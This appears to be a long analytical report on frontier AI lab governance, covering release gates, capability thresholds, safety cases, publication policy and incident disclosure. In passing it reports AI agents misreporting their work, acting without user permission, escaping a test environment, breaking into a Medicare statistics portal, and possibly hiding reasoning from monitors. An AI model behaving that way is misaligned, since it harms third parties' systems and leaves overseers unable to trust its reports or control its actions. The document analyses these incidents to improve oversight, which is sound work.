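The most visible result of a gate so far is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In Wall Street Journal extracts quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explains that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

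This case shows that a lab can stop a release late, but it was a fairly easy test of the release review. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but safety staff distrust. OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base, so the decision stopped a product but didn't end development. Reviewers of the next training run would have to ask whether the developers know why the model became less honest, since they might otherwise train the same fault into its successor.

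### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU Code

Most large developers tie their biggest decisions to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

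OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, more than three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. If safeguards during development depend on a threshold, a lab may not add them until after the first incident.

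Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up machine learning research, and for misalignment. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared was similar, with required safeguards for each threshold, but Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. The new version is built around plans for future safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

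DeepMind's approach is closer to a decision rule, because a test result triggers a response that the company has set in advance. Anthropic's risk reports can include more kinds of evidence, but they depend more on the judgment of whoever weighs it, which is a risk. METR found, for example, that one report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Competition can also lead a company to change its thresholds. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to check that it doesn't substantially increase the overall risk of severe harm.

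The law now requires some of this. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The Code also provides for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by, for example, the time since the last evaluation, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or who has access. The triggers are easy to recognise, as a good checklist requires, and they produce warnings before the release date. However, these evaluations measure the model, and the fault on 20 September was in the environment, so even daily evaluations could have missed it.

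A framework can also leave out much of what happens inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how it complies with SB 53 and the Code, applies to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A test that caused another company a few million dollars of damage would fall far below those thresholds, even if it revealed a weakness that could later cause a much larger loss.

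### Checklists, thresholds and safety cases compared

| | Risk checklist | Capability threshold | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Answers to fixed questions about one decision | Tests of what a model can do, with expert judgement | An argument about the model, its safeguards and its setting, with evidence |
| Who decides | The employee who follows the decision rule, or a reviewer | At OpenAI, the leadership, on the advice of a group of safety leaders | In OpenAI's proposal, the research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist |
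| How it fails | Nobody checks an answer, or the right question is missing | Tests underestimate the model, or the danger isn't a matter of capability | An assumption is false, or the writers look only for evidence in favour |

Thresholds are the easiest of the three to compare across models, but they miss some dangers. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in its behaviour, and a stricter limit on capability would not have identified them. Tests can also miss abilities that appear once someone gives the model better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Its final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so even a numerical threshold leaves room for discretion.

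A safety case can cover both the model's behaviour and its environment, but one wrong assumption can undermine a long argument. A lab can't recheck a hundred pages of argument before every experiment, but it can list the assumptions and turn each one into a checklist question. For example, "The model cannot access the live internet" becomes "Has anyone tried to get out of this environment since it last changed, and did they fail?" OpenAI's framework already requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and each of those conditions could also become a question.

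The three tools can then work together. A threshold determines how demanding the review has to be, the safety case explains why the risk is acceptable, and the checklist shows whether that explanation still applies on the day of the decision.

### Criticism of safety cases

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are useful. Ryan Greenblatt thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think about evidence. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case.

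Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety researchers at the University of York, reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that both objections apply to a distorted version of the method. They point out that a proper safety case involves testing and collecting evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. They agree with the critics that a badly made case can degenerate into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company already wants to do.

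Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. Many of the proposed cases argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are one step among many. They also found a template that gives evidence for a claim but no argument connecting the two, so readers would have to work out why the evidence is sufficient.

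The best-known proposal, by Clymer and colleagues, deliberately focuses on deployment, though they think developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues consider this inadequate because it still separates stages of a model's life that affect one another. A choice made in training can matter later, for example if a model learns to shape its reasoning and a monitor depends on that reasoning during internal use. OpenAI's guidelines address half of this criticism. They apply before release and would have covered the September run, but they leave out internal and external deployment.

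Long (2026), writing from within the safety engineering community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it isn't clear how to apply the field's established methods to advanced AI. With these methods, engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then describe the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with the risks outside it.

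Both steps are much easier for an engine than for an agent that looks for new routes to its goal. In September, a service that nobody had thought of as one of the model's tools became one. A lab can respond by drawing the boundary around everything the model could access, as OpenAI now proposes, but a more capable model can access more things. Safety cases can still be useful, but Long's objection means that a lab should be less confident in one when the model is much more capable than the last model for which the argument held.

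thezvi worries that any list of dangers will tempt people to treat it as complete, and recommends counting an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would give a lab many more warnings. In September, the agent's blocked requests to outside sites came before the successful one, and each was a reason to look at the run.

### Who checks the claims

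A safety case needs an outside check for the same reason a research project does. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record from internal use would be weak evidence if models could hide such reasoning.

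Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Even so, four outside organisations with access to training data and unreleased models can verify far more than a reader of a published report can.

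### A checklist for the four decisions

The following questions are for a lab that already has a safety framework and some form of safety case. The lab can use them to check whether those documents still fit the situation.

| Decision point | Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Has someone tested each assumption in the safety case on the present set-up? | A dated test report for each assumption | If no, do not start |
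| Starting a training run or a test | Did the last unannounced drill stop a run within the time limit? | The drill's log | If no, do not leave the run unattended until a drill succeeds |
| Running a test | Has a red team failed to get out of this environment since it last changed? | A record of changes and of the attempts | If no, switch off the model's tools or postpone the test |
| Allowing internal use | Will the model have access to anything it could not reach during training? | The two lists of permissions, side by side | If yes, a reviewer approves each addition |
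| Releasing a model | Did the model do worse than its predecessor on any test of alignment or monitorability? | Scores for both on the same tests | If yes, do not release without a written reason from the senior people who approve releases |

The last question would have flagged GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also have flagged GPT-6 Astra for its lower monitorability. The rule requires a written reason because a model will often be better in one respect and worse in another, and a complete ban would stop almost every release.

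Thoroughly testing an environment after every change may be impractical if engineers change it several times a day. A lab could run a short automated test after each change and a thorough one every few weeks, or after any change to the network. It should also let the checks expire, because an answer verified in March no longer counts as verified in September if nobody knows what has changed since.

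Internal use is the hardest of the four to control with a single review. After a model passes, one team may connect it to the company's calendar, another may connect it to the company's code, and a third may let it start experiments without asking. Each addition seems minor, but together they can give the model more freedom than the reviewers considered, so the checklist should apply again whenever someone grants a new permission.

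## Publishing research

Publishing a paper can help someone do harm or help a competitor catch up, and Koessler and Schuett suggest asking about both. The two questions need separate answers because they concern different readers. A fraudster may need a tool that works without changes, whereas the staff of a competing lab can write the code themselves once they know the idea.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses the danger of misuse by examining when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It leaves out competition between labs and the benefits of science unrelated to security, so it is only one input to the decision to publish.

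### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing research makes no difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves, learning it from one another, or reading a similar paper by another group. Researchers often use the last possibility to justify publishing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think it shouldn't count. Every group with the same result could make the same argument, and then all of them would publish. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

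Publishing a paper also makes no difference to attackers who can't use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and a lot of further knowledge. Even a paper meant for defenders can help an attacker, since someone who knows how a detector works can look for ways around it.

The readers who gain most are therefore those who can apply the result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Suppose a lab has a new method for imitating voices and wants to know how much publication would help three groups. For a rough estimate, it can multiply the chance that a group wouldn't find the method anyway by the chance that the group could use what the lab publishes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

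| Group | Would find it anyway | Could use the paper | Difference made by the paper | Could use the paper and code | Difference made by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Criminal gangs | 20% | 60% | 48% | 90% | 72% |
| A state's intelligence agency | 90% | 95% | 10% | 99% | 10% |

The paper alone matters mostly to the gangs. Adding the code makes a large difference to amateurs and almost none to the intelligence agency, so the lab should decide separately whether to publish the code. But the percentages don't account for how much harm each group could do. If the agency could do a thousand times as much damage as an amateur, its 10% would be the most worrying figure in the table.

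Defenders benefit from a publication if they learn something new that they can act on. This is often true of software flaws, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, one building at a time. Some knowledge has hardly any defensive use. The design of a centrifuge, for example, helps a country enrich uranium but does little to help its neighbours protect themselves.

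Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also use the detector to screen their own output. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat, found that articles that had got past its detector once were harder to detect afterwards.

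The defenders may not need the paper either. Large online platforms employ many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to make the same discovery independently. From a preliminary analysis, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis doesn't apply equally to all AI research. For instance, if a paper describes a way for models to find flaws in software, the defence is still to patch them, and the norms of computer security may fit quite well.

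### Questions for the author and the reviewer

A lab can turn these factors into questions, and add one about competitors.

| Question | Evidence | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups could use this result for serious harm but would probably not find it themselves? | A specialist's estimate for each group, with and without the code | If there are any, do not submit without review |
| What would an attacker still need after reading the paper? | A colleague's list of missing steps, skills and equipment | If the list is empty or short, take out details until it is long, or withhold the paper |
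| Who could fix the weakness, and how long would the fix take to reach most of the people at risk? | A written reply from the organisation that would fix it | If a fix is possible, wait until it has spread; if not, leave out the details that an attacker needs |
| Would defenders learn anything that they don't already know? | Comments from a defender who has read the draft | If no, do not count "raising awareness" as a benefit |
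| Would this lab change its plans if a competitor published the same paper? | An answer from the head of the team that would use the result | If yes, a reviewer considers a delay or a shorter paper |

The last question comes from a ten-item questionnaire for AI labs that Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues designed in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Staff can answer this question from their own plans, but the answer can mislead if the lab is far ahead of or behind other labs, since a result that is useless to the leader may save everyone else a year.

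Wasil and colleagues suggest that a board with at least one member from each of the lab's technical safety, governance and security teams should review the completed questionnaire. The board would read each paper's abstract first and exempt harmless papers. Members might fear retaliation for advising against a paper that the lab's leaders wanted to publish, so it helps if the leaders discuss disagreements openly.

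### Options between full release and silence

Labs don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They have at least four other options:

- A lab can delay publication, which is useful if defenders do something with the time. A six-month delay before a paper on imitating voices achieves little if nobody works on a defence during those six months.
- It can leave out details such as the code, the training data or the settings. This stops readers with little skill, but a competing lab that knows the main idea can often work out the rest.
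- It can share the full paper only with selected readers, such as the company whose product has the weakness or a group that studies defences.
- It can let people use a model through a website or an interface without giving them its weights. The lab can then watch for misuse and close accounts, which it can't do once people have their own copies.

Wasil and colleagues propose a way for scientists to delay publication and keep their claim to a discovery. Scientists would write the paper, store it in an encrypted archive with a time stamp, and publish it when another team publishes something similar or a set time has passed. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the 17th century and revealed the solution later. But if every lab used such an archive, no paper would come out until a time limit passed, so the choice of limit would be important.

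Sharing research with selected readers becomes riskier as the group grows. If each person independently has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% for 100 people and 92% for 500. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for 100 people, which is the chance that nobody leaks.) Model weights can also leak. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

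A lab that withholds a paper can still publish it next year, but it can't take back a paper that people have downloaded. Wasil and colleagues think this asymmetry should matter when the lab is very uncertain. The argument has limits, because a delay can't be undone either. If the paper describes a flaw in a product people already use, they remain exposed while the lab waits.

### The staged release of GPT-2

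OpenAI tried several of these options in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. It trained the model in four sizes and released them one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums and gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports minimal evidence of misuse. Some people discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions. A lab that publicly calls a result too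 dangerous to release can therefore attract the people it is worried about.

One group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist texts and found that it quickly picked up the ideology of each. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain tested whether readers found its news stories credible. With hand-picked stories, about 66% did for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger versions, similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. A later test without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million version and the next size up. The increase in size at each release was thus a poor guide to the increase in risk, and the August release may have mattered more than the final one.

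OpenAI also used the time to build a detector, which recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flags could be by people if few posts come from the model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts (an invented share) come from the model, and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 950 of the model's 1,000 posts but also flag 4,950 posts by people, so about five out of six flags would be false. Solaiman and colleagues recommend combining such detectors with other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

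OpenAI's delay in releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 didn't keep the technology exclusive. Two master's students at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to show how easy this was. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2 and planned to release his version, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI concluded that keeping the larger versions secret would no longer stop a motivated group from building its own.

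GPT-2's release showed that a lab can release a model in stages and learn something between them, but it is much weaker evidence that staging prevents harm. Misuse may have been rare because OpenAI held back the larger versions, or because GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI could watch only public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled criminals and states could have used the model without anyone noticing. A lab that releases a model in stages should write down before each stage what evidence would make it stop, since it could otherwise justify any release by saying it had seen no misuse.

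### Hundreds of papers from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that it had neither released nor named. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups and translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

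A checklist about misuse would approve nearly all of this mathematics, because hardly any of it helps a criminal. The concern was whether anyone could check so much of it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the results without one and promised to keep earlier versions public.

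OpenAI had taken advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over what a company does.

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release of AI-generated results would mean and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains that mathematicians normally understand, verify and take responsibility for the arguments in their papers. A company can now publish a proof that none of its staff understand. The group gave advice on how to release such results, but also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

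OpenAI followed only part of the advice. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, citing Scientific American, reports that the company did not publish the prompts.

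The number of manuscripts is a problem for any review board. Wasil and colleagues thought the workload would be manageable because OpenAI's website listed only 18 publications for 2022. In October 2026 the company published 40 times that number in one day. A lab that publishes at this rate can't send every paper to three busy specialists. It could review a line of research as a whole, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest for other reasons, and approve individual papers that stay within it. The lines have to be narrow. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier release, covers lattice cryptography, among other subjects. Some modern encryption depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, so a result in that field needs a check that a result in pure geometry doesn't.

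### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers thought the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results in which Google's Gemini models compared badly with others. One person said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy.

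These sources are unnamed, and a company is entitled to keep trade secrets. But a lab that has a review process for dangerous research can easily use it to hold back embarrassing or valuable research too, and outsiders will see only that a paper didn't appear. The motives are hardest to tell apart when the stated risk is competitive dynamics, because withholding a better training method may slow down a dangerous race and also keeps the lab in the lead.

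A form can separate the reasons by making staff choose one and then answer a question that is awkward if they chose the wrong reason.

| Reason for withholding | Test question | Who decides | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Would the lab give the details to a trusted defender who works for a competitor? | A specialist in the danger | When defenders have a fix in place, with a review every six months |
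| Competitive dynamics | Would the lab want its competitors to withhold the same result? | The governance team | When another group publishes something similar |
| Commercial advantage | None needed | The business side | After a fixed period |

The second test works because a lab that only wanted an advantage would gladly read its competitors' papers. Staff can still answer dishonestly or talk themselves into the more respectable reason. The lab's directors should therefore see how often staff give each reason and compare the answers with what the lab did. If the lab cited misuse as its reason for withholding 30 papers but shared none of them with a defender, it probably had another reason.

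If two reasons apply to the same paper, the form should list both, and each should expire separately. A lab could also adopt a rule that commercial reasons alone can never delay publication of a finding that one of its products is unsafe. Such a form would clarify omissions like OpenAI's missing prompts. A prompt asking for a proof of a conjecture is unlikely to help an attacker, but it might show competitors how to get similar results.

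Wasil and colleagues point out that papers attract investors and talented staff, so commercial motives can favour publishing as well as secrecy. The form should therefore also ask for the reason to publish, because helping recruitment is a poor reason to accept a risk of misuse.

### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Many researchers object that restrictions do more harm than the papers would. Outsiders need to see work to find its bugs, repeat its experiments and build defences against it. The Grover team released its fake-news generator partly because the model was also good at recognising its own articles. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are sympathetic to caution, accept that openness lets outsiders see some of what labs are working on, which they need to hold labs accountable.

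The objection is most convincing when the research is about the lab's own product, because a lab that can withhold any paper as "dangerous" can hide a study showing that its safeguards fail. It is less convincing when the lab withholds only the details of an attack, because most outsiders can judge a safeguard from its failure rate and the test method without a working copy of the attack.

Giving selected researchers access is a partial solution, but the lab usually selects them, and they may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends audits during a staged release and a neutral board to decide who gets early access. The board would need funding, and it would have to keep secrets and resist pressure from the lab.

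Safety research needs an exemption from long delays because its purpose is to help other labs. Wasil and colleagues suggest letting a team appeal a delay by arguing that the benefit to safety outweighs the danger. A lab could go further and publish safety results by default, so that anyone who wants to withhold one has to give a reason. It would then need a definition of safety results that excludes capability gains presented as safety work, a problem that the x-risk sheet for choosing projects is also meant to address.

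### What happened when conferences required forms

Conferences have tried forms on far more papers than any lab has. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced this requirement with a checklist, which covers reproducibility and good research practice as well as possible harm to society.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a sample of the 2020 statements. They discuss bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other topics, and vary in how specific and how certain they are. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collects the statements from all the papers at the conference and concludes that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open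 discussion. Both studies examine what researchers wrote, so neither can show whether writing the statements led anyone to change their research.

There is better evidence that a checklist can change what authors report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced in 2020. After its introduction, papers more often gave details such as training settings and computing cost. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code, but reviewers rated those about 8% higher for reproducibility. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Better papers might report more, but this correlation also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when the truth is "partly". The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in reporting might have happened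 without the checklist.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) describes a 2024 NeurIPS trial of an AI assistant for checking authors' checklist answers. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it before the deadline. More than 70% of survey respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The volunteers were probably keener on the idea than most authors.

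The researchers also tried to trick the assistant and found that made-up justifications could raise the ratings it gave. An AI lab should expect the same if one model writes the answers on a publication form and another reviews them, so a person still has to check the evidence. For the first two questions on the form, that means reading the specialist's estimate and the colleague's list of missing steps, and asking what the authors removed from the paper as a result.

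## Communicating with people outside the lab

A lab can change what competitors, investors and regulators do without releasing any technology. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked people with good track records in forecasting competitions how the launch might add to "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between labs would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. They predicted how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and how OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

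The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months to release GPT-4, and also if it promoted the model more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI added that quiet publicity had limited effect in recent launches, especially when a model had new abilities that anyone could try.

This is weak evidence, and OpenAI called the approach experimental. It reported the direction of the effects but not their size. It also launched GPT-4 without the extra six-month delay, so nobody can check the forecast of what that delay would do. Labs are also unlikely to learn the answer from experience soon. Suppose competitors bring a release forward after 60% of loud launches and 50% of quiet ones (both figures are invented). A lab would need nearly 400 launches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For now, whoever reviews a draft statement has to reason about how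 it might affect its readers.

### How a statement changes other people's plans

A claim that something works can be valuable to a competitor even if it contains no technical detail. In an invented example, a competitor is considering a project that would cost $50 million and bring in $200 million if it succeeded. Its managers put the chance of success at 20%, so the expected return is $40 million and they turn the project down. Then another lab announces that it has solved the same problem. The managers raise their estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $120 million, and they start work.

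Investors can make the same calculation and offer the competitor money. Regulators may delay a safety rule if they believe existing safeguards work, or drop it if they believe a foreign company is about to overtake a domestic one. OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was higher demand for competitors' products in other countries.

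Koessler and Schuett suggest only one question here, about competitive dynamics. It suits a product launch but is much less suitable for a warning to the victim of a break-in, who needs the information regardless of how competitors react.

### Capability claims

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 test with a score of 99.9%. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best result was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

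ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
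| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own features. But many people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With both models on the same harness, the gain was about 55 percentage points, not 92. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Managers at another lab who saw only the larger gap might overestimate how far behind they were and cut safety work to catch up.

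OpenAI also presented the result as a sign that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize disagreed, pointing out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". A hurried reader could take his praise as support for the claim about AGI.

The journalist Emily Forlini compared archived versions of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed, TNW reports. The listed hallucination rate for Astra, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. A few of the edits favoured competitors. The draft that journalists received in advance gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which is the adapter's score at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best of the six effort settings that ARC Prize tested.

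Such changes aren't necessarily dishonest. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, while developers are still settling the model version and the test conditions. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A lab could adopt this as a decision rule with almost no extra work.

The drawback of explaining the test conditions is that it shows competitors where the gain came from, and a harness may be much cheaper to copy than a model. Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level of the test. Leaving the explanation out for competitive reasons alone would still be a mistake, because competitors who overestimate a gap may also race harder, and here ARC Prize had published the details anyway.

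### Telling people about an incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

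| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From the record to the email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until someone at the agency saw it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | From 10 September | Nine days |

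Better monitoring could have shortened the first stage. A communication checklist would have been most useful in the second, when OpenAI knew about the break-in and Australia didn't.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called OpenAI's response to the break-in "not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, he said in testimony quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

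If the lab waits for facts before warning someone, it leaves them exposed in the meantime. It is reasonable to worry that an early warning may be wrong and waste the recipient's time, but the lab can correct a wrong warning the next day. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, so other attackers could probably have used it for almost three months after the agent did.

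On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for a legal duty to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" after certain break-ins by AI models (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI emailed Services Australia the same day, US time, four weeks after it had recorded the break-in. Lehane may not have known about the case. If so, the policy staff were recommending a rule that their colleagues were failing to follow, which is a good reason for both teams to use the same checklist.

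Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify people immediately, even if it had only partial information. OpenAI had already told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. The company also promised regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Updates are important because a quick first notice will often contain mistakes.

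After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing its models' activity, and it has notified more than 100 organisations as a result. Information Age reports that the review costs more than $500,000 a day and has about 50 petabytes of data to cover. The number of notices doesn't show how many incidents the review has missed.

Outsiders can find some incidents themselves. Fortune (2026) described a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, where agents had made almost 30 edits and left links to help one another with tasks. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded tens of thousands of the agents' visits, along with one user's access key. Anyone could see those pages, but Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A lab that kept quiet about an incident on a private system would often get away with it, so a rule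 requiring disclosure would work better than relying on the fear of exposure.

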